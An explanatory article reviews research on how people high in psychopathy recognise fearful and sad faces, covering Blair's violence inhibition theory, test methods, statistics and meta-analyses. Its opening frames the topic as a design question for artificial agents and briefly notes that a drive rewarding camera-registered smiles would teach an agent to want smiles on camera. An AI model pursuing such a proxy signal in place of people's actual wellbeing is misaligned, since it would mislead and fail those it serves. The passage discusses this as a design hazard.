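# Fear and sadness recognition in psychopathy, and artificial social drives triggered by distress signals

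## What is a distress cue, and how is the ability to recognise one measured?

A distress cue is an outward sign that someone is suffering or afraid, such as a fearful or sad face, a cry or tears. The psychologist James Blair has proposed that these signs normally stop people from hurting one another, and people high in psychopathy (a personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of remorse, manipulation and antisocial conduct) reportedly recognise them less well than others do. If an engineer gave an artificial agent a similar mechanism, so that signs of distress triggered its concern for people, how would it respond to someone who suffers without showing it, or who shows distress she does not feel?

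Distress cues are easy to confuse with suffering because the two usually occur together. When a child falls, injures her knee and cries from the pain, the injury is a harm, the pain is a state and the crying is a cue. Each can occur without the others. An actor can weep without feeling grief, and a frightened patient can keep a straight face in front of his family. A woman whose adviser is secretly emptying her pension has been harmed, though she neither feels nor shows distress. Someone who thinks only felt experience can be bad for a person may reject that last example, but lead in tap water also damages people years before they feel ill.

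The design question also needs two terms from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number afterwards, and shifts towards the actions that tend to bring higher numbers. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. For a chess program it might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program comes to favour a sheltered king because sheltered kings tend to precede wins, even though the programmer never rewarded them directly. An innate drive is a source of reward or punishment that the agent has without learning it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that human brains also have something like a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that every human desire, including compassion, comes from it directly or indirectly. Both terms are useful even if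 he is wrong about the brain.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes's examples of drives a programmer could choose include kindness to one's friends and correctly predicting stock prices, which has no human counterpart. What the agent comes to want depends on when the drive actually gives reward. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that the agent unlearns a desire unless it matches some persistent pattern in the reward. He treats the name of a social drive as shorthand for all the thoughts and situations that trigger it in an actual life. So if a drive named "kindness" gives reward whenever a camera registers a smile, the agent learns to want smiles on camera.

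### Psychopathy as a matter of degree

The human evidence comes mostly from people rated on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their institutional file, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. People in the general population typically score 4 or 5, according to *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies). Hare proposed 30 as the threshold for classifying someone as a psychopath. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.2% of adults and up to a quarter of prisoners reach that threshold.

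In *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007) tested whether a PCL-R score of 30 marks a real boundary. They examined the ratings of 4,865 male offenders, 19% of whom scored 30 or more. They compared these ratings with two simulated datasets, one containing a hidden category of psychopaths and one in which people differed only by degree. The real ratings resembled the data without a category. Guay and his co-authors, including Hare, concluded that courts should stop calling defendants psychopaths and instead describe them as high on measures of psychopathy. They allowed that measures closer to the biology might still reveal a distinct group.

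The PCL-R cutoff of 30 is a convention, so some researchers use a lower one. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young violent offenders in Sweden, notes that some researchers have suggested 25 for Europe. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* explains that raters who work from files without an interview have also used about 25, because files alone give slightly low scores for people at the top of the scale. Even where 30 is the nominal standard, many groups fall short of it. In over half of the PCL-R studies that reported scores in the 2025 meta-analysis, the "high psychopathy" group averaged below 30, so "high" often means high relative to the rest of the sample. No group averaged above 33.65.

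The total score also combines two groups of traits. Eight items cover interpersonal and affective traits, such as manipulation and lack of remorse; ten cover an impulsive lifestyle and antisocial conduct; two belong to neither group. A man with the maximum score on the lifestyle and antisocial items and on the two ungrouped items has 24 points. He needs at least 6 interpersonal and affective points to reach the cut-off of 30, but only 1 to reach 25. The lower cut-off can therefore in principle admit someone with almost none of the emotional coldness that the theory of distress cues concerns, though few real people will have such scores because the two groups correlate. Among the 804 prisoners of Radecki and colleagues, interpersonal and affective scores were independently linked to weaker concern for unfortunate others, and antisocial scores to a weaker habit of taking another's point of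 view. Both empathy measures were questionnaires, and answers from people rated partly for manipulation deserve some caution.

In children and adolescents researchers mostly study callous-unemotional traits: lack of guilt, lack of empathy, shallow emotion, and unconcern about one's performance at school or elsewhere. Díaz-Vázquez, López-Romero and Romero (2024), in *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, describe them as the affective dimension of psychopathy and a putative precursor of the adult pattern. They have a place in diagnosis as well. Conduct disorder is a persistent pattern of violating other people's rights and the rules for one's age, and the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 lets a clinician add "limited prosocial emotions" to it when a child has shown at least two of the four features over twelve months, across several relationships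 and settings, as *Cultivating conscience* sets out. But the traits also occur in children without serious conduct problems, according to *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?*

In the samples that researchers test, callous-unemotional traits usually occur alongside other psychopathic traits. Kohls, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), in *Psychopathy traits and their link to emotion recognition impairments in conduct disorder*, gave 538 young people with conduct disorder a 50-item self-report questionnaire. Of the 139 who scored high on callous-unemotional traits, 94 also scored high on grandiose and manipulative traits, on impulsive and irresponsible ones, or on both. So when a study compares youths with high and low callous-unemotional traits, the groups will usually differ in these other traits too.

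### A recognition test, step by step

In most of this research, participants say which emotion a face shows. *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents* (Fairchild, Van Goozen and colleagues, 2009) used a common version of this task, the Emotion Hexagon. Its images are made from photographs of one person posing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust and anger. A computer blends each of the six pairs of neighbouring expressions in five proportions, from 90:10 through 50:50 to 10:90, to make 30 images.

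The participant sees one image at a time, in random order, for at most five seconds, and presses a key for one of six emotion labels, with no time limit for answering and no feedback. An answer is correct if it names the stronger emotion in the blend, and even mixes are not scored. After a practice round, the participant goes through the whole set five times. Each round has four scorable images of each emotion, so the score for each emotion ranges from 0 to 20. Recognition accuracy is that score divided by 20. Random guessing would give an average score of a little over 3 per emotion.

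Versions differ in ways that affect difficulty. Kohls and colleagues showed the same blends for three seconds and counted errors separately for the 90% and 70% images, assuming that stronger expressions are easier to recognise. *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* used the faces of ten models, blended from neutral towards each emotion, which participants judged at 10%, 55% and 90% strength.

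All of these tests measure how well participants label cues. The person in the photographs was posing, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a participant can tell real fear from an imitation. Choosing the right label also doesn't show that the face affected him emotionally.

Some emotions are also harder to recognise than others. In the study by Fairchild and colleagues, the comparison group of 40 boys without conduct disorder labelled 98% of happy faces correctly but 83% of fearful ones, and most of their errors on fearful faces were "surprise". Because scores for happiness are so close to the maximum, a group that is generally worse at recognising emotions can score much lower on fear but only slightly lower on happiness. This can look like a selective deficit, meaning one that is reliably larger for some emotions than for others.

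A habit of answering can mislead in the same way. Suppose three people who see equally well each look at 20 fearful and 20 surprised faces. Each correctly identifies 12 of each kind with certainty and is torn between "fear" and "surprise" on the other 8 of each. They differ only in what they answer when torn.

| When torn, the person answers | Fearful faces correct | Surprised faces correct | Times "fear" was the answer | Corrected fear score |
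|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fear" half the time | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 | 0.64 |
| always "fear" | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 28 | 0.71 |
| always "surprise" | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

All three people get 32 of the 40 faces right, but their accuracy on fear alone ranges from 60% to 100%. A group that was slightly reluctant to say "fear" would therefore seem to have trouble recognising fearful faces. Psychologists call this tendency to favour or avoid a label response bias. The usual correction is the unbiased hit rate, which *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization* gives as A² / (B × C), where A is the number of correct answers for an emotion, B is the number of faces that showed it, and C is the number of times the person chose that label. The person who said "fear" 28 times and got all 20 fearful faces right scores 20² / (20 × 28) = 0.71. The correction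 narrows the gap between the three people but doesn't close it.

Readers can check the size of this problem in a real sample when researchers publish the wrong answers along with the right ones, as Fairchild and colleagues did. Boys whose conduct disorder began in adolescence labelled 72% of fearful faces correctly, against 83% in the comparison group, and they also chose "fear" somewhat less often overall. Applying the formula to the group percentages gives about 0.58 against 0.69. These figures are rough because the correction should be applied to each person's answers, but a reluctance to say "fear" does not seem to explain the difference in that study.

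### Reading a group difference

Studies use different tests, so pooling their results requires a common scale. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two group means in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their mean. Suppose 20 people high in psychopathy average 14 out of 20 on fearful faces, 20 comparison people average 16, and the standard deviation in both groups is 4. The difference is (14 − 16) / 4 = −0.50. Small samples slightly exaggerate such differences, so Hedges' correction for 40 people multiplies this one by 0.98, which gives g = −0.49. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a medium difference is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69 in 100 of the comparison group would score higher than the average person in the high-psychopathy group, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no difference.

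Another 40 people would give a somewhat different g. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. For the invented study, the standard error, which measures how much g varies from sample to sample, is about 0.32, so the interval is −0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.32, or −1.12 to 0.14. That range includes both a large deficit and no deficit, so the study leaves open whether there is a deficit. Pooling studies narrows the interval. The thirteen studies in *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* together give g = −0.24 for facial emotions in general, with an interval from −0.41 to −0.06.

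To show that a deficit is selective, one must show that the gaps for two emotions differ from each other, not just that one gap is statistically significant and the other isn't. In the sample of Fairchild and colleagues, boys with adolescence-onset conduct disorder differed reliably from the comparison group only on fear. Their shortfall had an effect size of 0.29 for fear and 0.21 for anger, on a scale where 0.10 is small and 0.30 is medium. If the groups did not really differ, the chance of a gap at least that large would be 0.007 for fear and 0.054 for anger, so only fear met the researchers' threshold of 0.008. These comparisons do not test whether the boys were worse at recognising fear than anger.

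Heterogeneity is the extent to which studies disagree by more than chance would explain. To measure it, statisticians add up the squared distances of the individual results from the pooled value, giving more weight to more precise studies. If thirteen studies all measured the same effect, chance would bring that sum to about 12, one less than the number of studies. If the sum is 20, the share of the variation beyond chance, called I², is (20 − 12) / 20 = 40%. The 2025 meta-analysis has an I² of 37%. Some disagreement is to be expected, because eleven of its thirteen studies tested prisoners, forensic patients or people with a history of offending, while two tested healthy young adults.

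## Why should fear and sadness matter more than other emotions?

Blair's answer draws on ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions. Ethologists had noticed that in various social species an attacker stops when its opponent makes a gesture of submission, as when a losing dog bares its throat. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt held that humans also have inhibitions against killing their own kind, and a 2011 article in the *Human Ethology Bulletin* considered whether military psychology and neuroscience had vindicated him. In the mid-1990s Blair proposed that people have a functional equivalent of the animals' response, triggered by sad or fearful expressions, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism.

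Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006) restate the original idea in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*. When someone sees a distress cue, the mechanism raises bodily arousal, draws attention to the cue and activates the brainstem's response to threat, which usually makes the observer freeze. The mechanism doesn't require evidence that violence is under way, so a boy would react in much the same way whether his sister was crying because he had just hit her or because she had lost a balloon.

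The mechanism's first function is to stop an attack that has already begun. A 2024 review, *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, divides this into perceiving the other person's distress and then ceasing to move, and cites an earlier finding that a sad face can end children's aggression. This works late and only at close range, because the victim must first be hurt or frightened and the attacker must be looking. The second function, on which Blair's account of morality mainly rests, is to teach people not to attack at all.

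### How a child learns that pushing is bad

Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, argued that the available evidence favoured teaching children right from wrong by drawing their attention to the victim. They said no evidence supported many psychologists' assumption that children learn this through punishment. They added that much of this learning happens among classmates and teachers, away from the parents.

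Suppose Tom, aged four, pushes Mia off a swing because he wants it, and she cries. Tom finds the crying unpleasant without having learned to, which makes it what conditioning researchers call an unconditioned stimulus. The idea of pushing is still active in his mind while the crying upsets him, so his brain strengthens the link between the two. The next time he thinks of pushing someone, the thought feels slightly unpleasant even before he acts. After enough repetitions, the thought alone puts him off.

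In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair explains why a smack would teach Tom to be wary of his father rather than of pushing. Conditioning attaches the unpleasantness to whatever predicts it best. The smack comes some time after the push, and only if an adult who is willing to smack him is there, so the best predictor is the adult. But Mia's crying follows the push whether or not his father is in the playground. The argument assumes that Mia cries; if she hid her distress, Tom would learn nothing from her about pushing.

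A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on Tom's reaction. Suppose the swing is worth 5 to him and Mia's crying has an unpleasantness of 10. The thought of pushing starts with an unpleasantness of 0, and each push moves it 30% of the way from its current level to 10. After one push it is at 3, so Tom pushes again. After two it is at 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1, which outweighs the swing, and he stops. Suppose the same crying has an unpleasantness of only 2 for another boy, Sam. For him the thought of pushing rises to 0.6, then to 1.02, and can never pass 2, so he keeps pushing as long as the swing is worth 5. The rule is a textbook one from conditioning research that Blair does not spell out, but his claim about psychopathy is that some children are in Sam's position.

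That claim has some support from research on parenting. Blair cites work by Wootton and colleagues in which parenting that encourages empathy was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in children with the emotional dysfunction of psychopathy. The result fits the theory, but it could also occur if these children cared little about pleasing their parents, so it doesn't show that the problem is specifically their response to distress cues.

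### The amygdala version

People high in psychopathy also learn poorly from unpleasant events that don't involve other people. In the experiments that Blair reviews, participants sit through a countdown to an electric shock while electrodes measure how much they sweat. Most offenders respond more strongly as the shock approaches, but psychopathic offenders respond less, and only when the shock is much nearer. A mechanism devoted to inhibiting violence would not explain this weaker, later response.

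Blair's later theory, the integrated emotion systems model, therefore assigns this role to a more general learning system, the amygdala. This small structure deep in each temporal lobe learns which things are good or bad from what accompanies them. Tom's amygdala links pushing to Mia's crying in the same way as it links a hot stove to pain. It then signals the expected outcome to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle of the front of the brain, which represents that outcome so that he can consider it when choosing. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, argues that both regions work poorly in psychopathy, but concedes that the prefrontal region may do so only because it receives too little input from the amygdala.

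It is less certain what exactly goes wrong in the amygdala. In his earlier chapter, Blair lists three possibilities: too little information about unpleasant events reaches it, its cells respond too weakly to what does reach it, or the connections between cells strengthen too little. He expected all three to have a similar effect, but in the swing example their effects differ. With either of the first two, a boy's aversion would never grow large enough to make him stop, as with Sam. The third would only slow his learning. A boy who found the crying as unpleasant as Tom does, but learned at a tenth of the speed, would stop after 23 pushes.

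The model predicts trouble with fear and sadness in particular because Blair links other expressions to different brain regions and different kinds of learning. An angry face signals to the observer that he has overstepped and that somebody, often of higher rank, may retaliate. Blair and colleagues link this response to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the side of the frontal lobe, which helps people change their behavior. A disgusted face mostly warns people off a food, and by extension off certain acts, especially sexual ones. It engages the insula, a fold of cortex also involved in learning taste aversions.

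| Expression | What the observer learns | Region Blair assigns to it | His expectation for psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, sadness | This act hurts someone | Amygdala | Impaired |
| Anger | This act breaks a rule and will provoke people | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Probably intact |
| Disgust | This food or act is repellent | Insula | Probably intact |

This scheme needs one more step to explain poor scores on recognition tests, because someone could name an expression correctly without being upset by it. That step is feedback from the amygdala to visual areas, which strengthens the representation of whatever aroused the amygdala. If a fearful face arouses the amygdala only weakly, the face gets less attention, and the observer has less information for choosing a label.

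The prediction is less sharp than it looks in the table. In Blair's model the amygdala also learns from pleasant things, including other people's happiness, and *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* lists happy faces among the signals people learn from in the model. A general fault in the amygdala should then affect how people process happy faces too. Blair avoids this consequence by placing the fault in learning from unpleasant events. He also admits that psychopathy is unlike an amygdala lesion, because some abilities that seem to involve the amygdala, such as telling what a person feels from the eyes alone, are intact, and he acknowledges isolated reports of trouble with disgust. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues compare his account with a rival one from Dadds and colleagues, who attribute the problem to poor attention to the eyes and so expect a broader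 deficit.

Measurements of bodily arousal test the theory more directly than recognition scores do. According to Blair, psychopathic individuals show weaker responses than others to pictures or signs of people in distress. Blair and Morton add that psychopaths lack this arousal but do well on demanding tests of working out what other people think. On that evidence, a psychopath can understand that his victim is afraid and be little moved by it.

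### Telling moral wrongs from broken conventions

The best-known test of the theory uses questions about rules, not faces. Most children agree that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but they say that hitting is wrong even if she allows it. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional wrong and hitting a moral wrong, and children distinguish the two from the age of about 39 months.

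Children seem to decide whether a wrong is moral or conventional by whether there is a victim. Blair and colleagues describe an experiment by Judith Smetana in which the wrong had a made-up name, "dool". Children treated dool as a moral wrong when they heard that X had done it and made Y cry, but as a breach of convention when they heard that X had done it and the teacher had told him off.

The theory explains this. Talking in class is bad because it makes people angry, and without the rule, that anger is no longer expected. Hitting is bad because of its link to the victim's distress, which remains whatever the teacher allows. Children with autism often find it hard to work out what others believe, but they still pass the test. Blair takes this to show that the lesson depends on reacting to distress rather than on working out what others think. It should follow that someone little affected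 by others' distress will treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only while a rule forbids it.

Blair tested this in 1995 on ten psychopathic and ten other patients in secure hospitals. The psychopathic patients failed to separate the two kinds of wrong, but Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that they tended to deny that any of the acts was acceptable, whoever permitted it. They treated talking in class like hitting, whereas the theory predicted that they would treat hitting like talking in class. Men whose release may depend on seeming reformed have a reason to condemn everything they are asked about, which could explain Blair's result whatever they privately thought. Blair also reports that children with psychopathic tendencies separate the two kinds of wrong less well than other children when they imagine that no rule applies.

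*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) removed the advantage of condemning everything by requiring 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort the acts into moral and conventional ones. A prisoner who called them all moral would get many wrong. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but some narrower components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong.

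This is the better study, with more than five times as many participants and a format that deals with the obvious flaw in the first. Blair's defenders can still reply that sorting acts correctly takes only knowledge of how other people classify them. A man can know that society counts hitting as a moral wrong in the way he knows that whales are mammals. But if the sorting task measures only knowledge, then failing it would also have told us little about feeling, and the 1995 result can no longer count as strong support for the theory.

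*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) tested judgments about causing distress more directly. It argues that the usual moral dilemmas, on which people high in psychopathy often answer like everyone else, measure abstract principles and can be answered through verbal reasoning alone. Its experiments on volunteers from the general population separated judgments about frightening someone from judgments about injuring someone. Psychopathic traits mainly affected judgments about causing fear, as one would expect if other people's fear doesn't register as a reason not to act. This deficit is narrower than a general blindness to moral wrongs, which is roughly how researchers interpreted the 1995 result for years.

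### Do distress cues make ordinary people kinder?

Blair's theory is about everyone, so it should also hold among people with few or no psychopathic traits. Marsh, a co-author of the 2006 paper, has done much of the work on this. *Accurate Identification of Fear Facial Expressions Predicts Prosocial Behavior* (Marsh, Kozak and Ambady, 2007) reports three studies of whether people who recognise fear more accurately behave more generously. In the first, people who identified fearful faces more accurately also gave more money and time to a person in need. In the third, accuracy in recognising fear predicted kind behaviour better than gender, mood or score on an empathy questionnaire did.

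These are correlations, so something else, such as a general habit of paying attention to people, could improve both test scores and generosity. An experiment gives better evidence of cause if the researcher decides who sees the fearful faces. In one such experiment, participants saw either fearful or neutral faces and then read stories about people in mild difficulty. Those who had seen fearful faces reported more sympathy and more desire to help, and the effect was largest in those who recognised fear best. However, the experiment recorded only what participants said they felt and wanted to do, not whether they helped anyone.

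The closest thing to a later replication is *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* (2018), which measured infants' responses to faces at seven months and their helpfulness at fourteen months. Responses to fearful faces predicted later altruism, while responses to happy and angry faces did not. Seven-month-olds have had little time to learn that they ought to care, so upbringing alone probably doesn't explain the finding. The finding is a correlation, though, and it covers fear but not sadness.

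The evidence for sad faces is more mixed. In the dictator game, one person decides alone how to divide money with another. *Between Joy and Sympathy* (2021) varied the recipient's expression and estimated how it changed generosity compared with a neutral face. The coefficient was 0.30 for sad faces, 0.69 for smiling ones, −0.89 for angry ones and −1.39 for disgusted ones. Sad faces increased giving, but smiles increased it more than twice as much. Recipients in a dictator game have no visible need, and sad faces may have a stronger effect when people can see a need. *The contribution of emotional empathy to approachability judgments assigned to emotional faces* (2015) cites a study of charity advertisements, where the need is plain, in which sad faces drew more donations than happy or neutral ones.

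Marsh, Ambady and Kleck (2005), in *The effects of fear and anger facial expressions*, found that angry faces made it easier for participants to make avoidance movements, as expected, but that fearful faces made approach easier. They took this as evidence against treating fear on a face as mainly threatening or aversive. The finding fits poorly with Blair's account of why the cues work, which describes fearful expressions as unpleasant to see, because people generally back away from unpleasant things. Both views could hold if people approach in order to end the distress, as when a parent who finds a baby's crying unbearable goes to the cot. But aversion alone doesn't explain the approach, because the parent could also shut the door. *Situational Context and Perceived Threat Modulate Approachability Judgements to Emotional Faces* (2015) suggests that the response depends on the setting, with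 people fleeing when they see fear on the face of someone running from a fire and helping when the frightened person is helpless.

### Wrongs with no visible victim

A man who cheats on his taxes doesn't see anyone cry, and neither does the pension adviser mentioned earlier, who transfers his client's savings to himself. Most people think both acts are wrong, and a theory based on distress cues has to explain how they come to think so.

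Part of Blair's answer is that the distress system doesn't handle every kind of wrong. Blair (2013) distinguishes at least three kinds of norm, based on victims, disgust and convention, each with its own form of emotional learning. The 2006 paper adds justice and fairness as a partly separate kind, about which little was then known from neuroscience. Tax evasion might belong there. The pension example is harder to place outside the norms about harming others. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* (2023), a review that summarises Blair's more recent work, includes theft and damage to property under those norms.

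The first reply for wrongs of that kind is learned association, which requires the distress cue during learning but not afterwards. A man who snatched toys as a child and saw other children cry will feel some aversion to taking what belongs to others, even from an empty house. Words can evoke this aversion too. Blair notes that a word such as "murder" becomes unpleasant through its associations, like any other stimulus, so an adviser who thinks of his transfer as "stealing" should feel some of the aversion he learned as a child. But the aversion extends only to acts that resemble the earlier ones or share their label. If he thinks of the transfer as "rebalancing", or if the harm is of a kind he has never seen upset anyone, nothing triggers the association.

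The second reply appeals to imagined distress. Blair and colleagues hold that people call an act wrong when it is intentional and the presence or expectation of victims makes it aversive, so the adviser could respond to picturing the client's face when she opens her statement. This extends the theory a long way, and it makes his response depend on what he believes about the client instead of anything he sees. Belief has a similar role in Smetana's research on abortion, where whether people treat it as a moral matter depends on whether they judge that it has a victim, which looking harder at the act would not settle.

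The theory is also harder to apply to environmental harm. Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, saying he doesn't care at all that it will also harm the environment. Asked whether he harmed the environment intentionally, 85% said yes. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Blair and colleagues attribute this gap to the unpleasant expectation that the thought of a harmed environment produces. They predicted that psychopathic people would not show the gap, and were testing this at the time. But a river can't show distress, so the unpleasantness of thinking about its pollution must come from what people believe about the damage or from attitudes they picked up from others.

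The philosopher Shaun Nichols made the opposite objection, that aversion covers too much. An earthquake causes enormous distress, but nobody considers it morally wrong. Blair and colleagues answer that an act counts as wrong, and not merely bad, when the person doing it intended harm or could expect it, as a drunk driver can. In 2007 Blair wrote that his model showed how someone comes to see an act as bad and to be avoided, but still did not show what further processes make it immoral. His *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality* (2017) bases moral development on two kinds of learning. One attaches value to things, as in Tom's case, and the other links a person's own responses to their outcomes.

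## What do the meta-analyses show?

If Blair is right, people high in psychopathy should have more trouble recognizing fearful and sad faces than other expressions. Most single studies are too small to show whether this trouble differs between emotions, so researchers have pooled them in four meta-analyses since 2007. The earliest covers antisocial people in general, and the later three cover people assessed for psychopathy.

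It matters whether the deficit is selective because a prisoner who is bored, tired or unused to tests will make more mistakes on all six emotions. A general deficit therefore reveals little about how he responds to distress. Boredom would not so easily explain a deficit that is larger for fear than for other expressions. Marsh and Blair (2007), in *Deficits in facial affect recognition among antisocial populations*, reasoned that a specific fear deficit would point to a fault in the amygdala, which processes fearful faces.

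### From a fear deficit to a general one

Marsh and Blair pooled 20 studies of people with disorders marked by antisocial behaviour, only some of whom were high in psychopathy, to look for consistent deficits in recognising any of the six expressions. Most participants were male, as *Conduct Symptoms and Emotion Recognition in Adolescent Boys with Externalization Problems* points out. Antisocial groups were worse at recognising fear and, to a smaller extent, sadness. The fear deficit went beyond a general impairment, and task difficulty alone did not explain it.

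Fear is among the hardest expressions to label, so Marsh and Blair checked whether difficulty explained the deficit. They ruled it out as the whole explanation, but it may still account for part of the deficit.

In 2011 Wilson, Juodis and Porter pooled 22 studies of psychopathy itself, with 1,387 participants, to compare two explanations for the deficit. If a faulty amygdala causes it, it should appear however participants answer. If the verbal demands of the task cause it, it should be larger when participants have to choose a word, as in the Emotion Hexagon, than when they can answer without words, such as by pointing to a matching face.

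*Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* describes meta-analytic evidence of weak overall deficits in recognizing fear, happiness and sadness. The deficits for fear, sadness and anger were larger in studies that required verbal answers. The anger result counts against Blair's expectation that recognition of anger would be intact. The effect of verbal answers also makes meta-analyses harder to compare, because one that includes more verbal tests will tend to report larger deficits for some emotions, regardless of its participants.

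*Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012) extended the question from faces to voices and postures. It covered 26 studies, with 29 experiments and 1,376 participants. People high in psychopathy were worse at recognizing several emotions, in voices as well as faces, and the deficits appeared in both adults and young people.

For faces, the deficits were significant for fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They were not significant for anger and disgust, as Blair would expect, since he assigns those emotions to regions outside the amygdala. But his theory did not predict a deficit for surprise, and it does not easily explain the one for happiness.

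The results for children and adolescents differed from those for adults. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues report that the young samples in the 2012 analysis had deficits for all the emotions, particularly anger, sadness and, most of all, fear. They also point out that most of the adults came from forensic settings, while most of the young participants came from schools, clinics and the wider community. The difference in results could therefore reflect either age or setting.

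Marsh and Blair took a specific deficit in recognizing fear as a sign of amygdala dysfunction. Dawel and colleagues found a broader deficit and judged it consistent with the same dysfunction, because recent theories give the amygdala a broad role in processing emotion. If amygdala dysfunction fits both a narrow deficit and a broad one, recognition scores are weak evidence of whether the amygdala is at fault.

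The 2011 and 2012 analyses probably include many of the same people, since the two teams drew on the same literature within about a year of each other and had almost the same number of participants, so they are not two independent confirmations.

### What newer reviews add

The most recent of the four meta-analyses, *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition*, comes from La Trobe University in Australia and covers only adults. The researchers screened 2,959 studies by title and abstract, read 60 in full and kept 13. Seven of these appeared between 2002 and 2010, early enough for the older meta-analyses to have used them. The analysis updates the earlier ones with only six studies, all from after 2012 and the newest from 2019.

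The La Trobe meta-analysis combines all the emotions into one effect size, g = −0.24. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the impairment extended across positive and negative emotions, which a single number can't show. The average would be −0.24 if g were −0.24 for each of the six emotions, but also if g were −0.72 for fear and sadness and zero for the other four. The published result is compatible with both patterns, though the first would count against Blair's prediction and the second would strongly support it.

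The fullest survey of research on children and adolescents is a systematic review by Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues, who searched for and selected studies by rules set in advance. They screened 3,215 abstracts, read 74 articles in full and excluded 24 of those. They predicted a broad deficit, but the results were mixed. Some studies found that young people with psychopathic traits had trouble recognising only fear, some found trouble with anger or sadness as well, and some with disgust or happiness. Others found no link between psychopathic traits and recognition, and a few found that youths with these traits recognised distress better than their peers.

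An earlier review of psychopathy and emotion by Brook and colleagues was also inconclusive. They found no clear pattern that task characteristics could explain, either for a deficit in particular emotions or for a general deficit.

*Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* (2025) is a scoping review, which maps the available research on a question without necessarily pooling it. Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata found no studies of how oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, affects emotion recognition in people with different kinds of psychopathic trait, so they compiled 66 articles that dealt with psychopathy or with oxytocin. Recognition results differed between people with mainly interpersonal and affective traits and those with mainly lifestyle and antisocial traits. In some cases, the two groups of traits were associated with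 opposite brain responses to negative expressions. A study that uses only a total psychopathy score would miss such differences.

| Synthesis | People studied | Size | Emotions with poorer recognition | Evidence on selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh and Blair | Antisocial groups, mostly male | 20 studies | Fear; sadness to a smaller extent | Fear deficit went beyond general impairment |
| Wilson, Juodis and Porter | People assessed for psychopathy | 22 investigations, 1,387 people | Fear, happiness and sadness, all weakly; larger for fear, sadness and anger with verbal answers | Main contrast was between verbal and other tasks |
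| Dawel and colleagues | Psychopathy, adults and young people | 26 studies, 1,376 people | Faces: fear, happiness, sadness, surprise; deficits in voices too | Several emotions affected; fear most affected in the young |
| *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* | Adults, mostly offenders | 13 studies | One pooled effect, g = −0.24 | None |
| Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues | Children and adolescents | 74 articles read in full, 24 excluded | Varies by study | Studies disagree |
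| Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues | Studies of psychopathy or of oxytocin | 66 articles | Varies with the kind of psychopathic trait | None pooled |

### Comparing one emotion with another

In the study by Fairchild and colleagues, the deficit was significant for fear and not for anger, but this did not show that the two deficits differed. Pooled results can mislead in the same way. Suppose the pooled g is −0.35 for fear and −0.20 for anger, each with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for fear (−0.59 to −0.11) excludes zero, while the interval for anger (−0.44 to 0.04) includes it. Whether the deficits differ depends on the gap of 0.15 between them and that gap's own standard error.

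If the two estimates came from different people, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17. Usually the same people label both emotions, so the errors in the two estimates tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel in the gap. With a correlation r between the estimates, the standard error is √(0.12² + 0.12² − 2r × 0.12 × 0.12). If r is 0.5, the standard error is 0.12, and the interval for the gap is 0.15 ± 0.24, or roughly −0.09 to 0.39. These invented results are compatible with no difference between fear and anger, and also with a much larger deficit for fear than for anger. The researchers would need about two and a half times as many participants for a gap of 0.15 to just reach significance.

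The opposite mistake is to infer from several significant deficits that recognition of all emotions is equally impaired. Suppose g is −0.60 for fear and −0.20 for happiness, each with a standard error of 0.10. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, though the one for happiness only barely does, but the fear deficit is three times as large. Reporting only that both are significant would hide a selective deficit.

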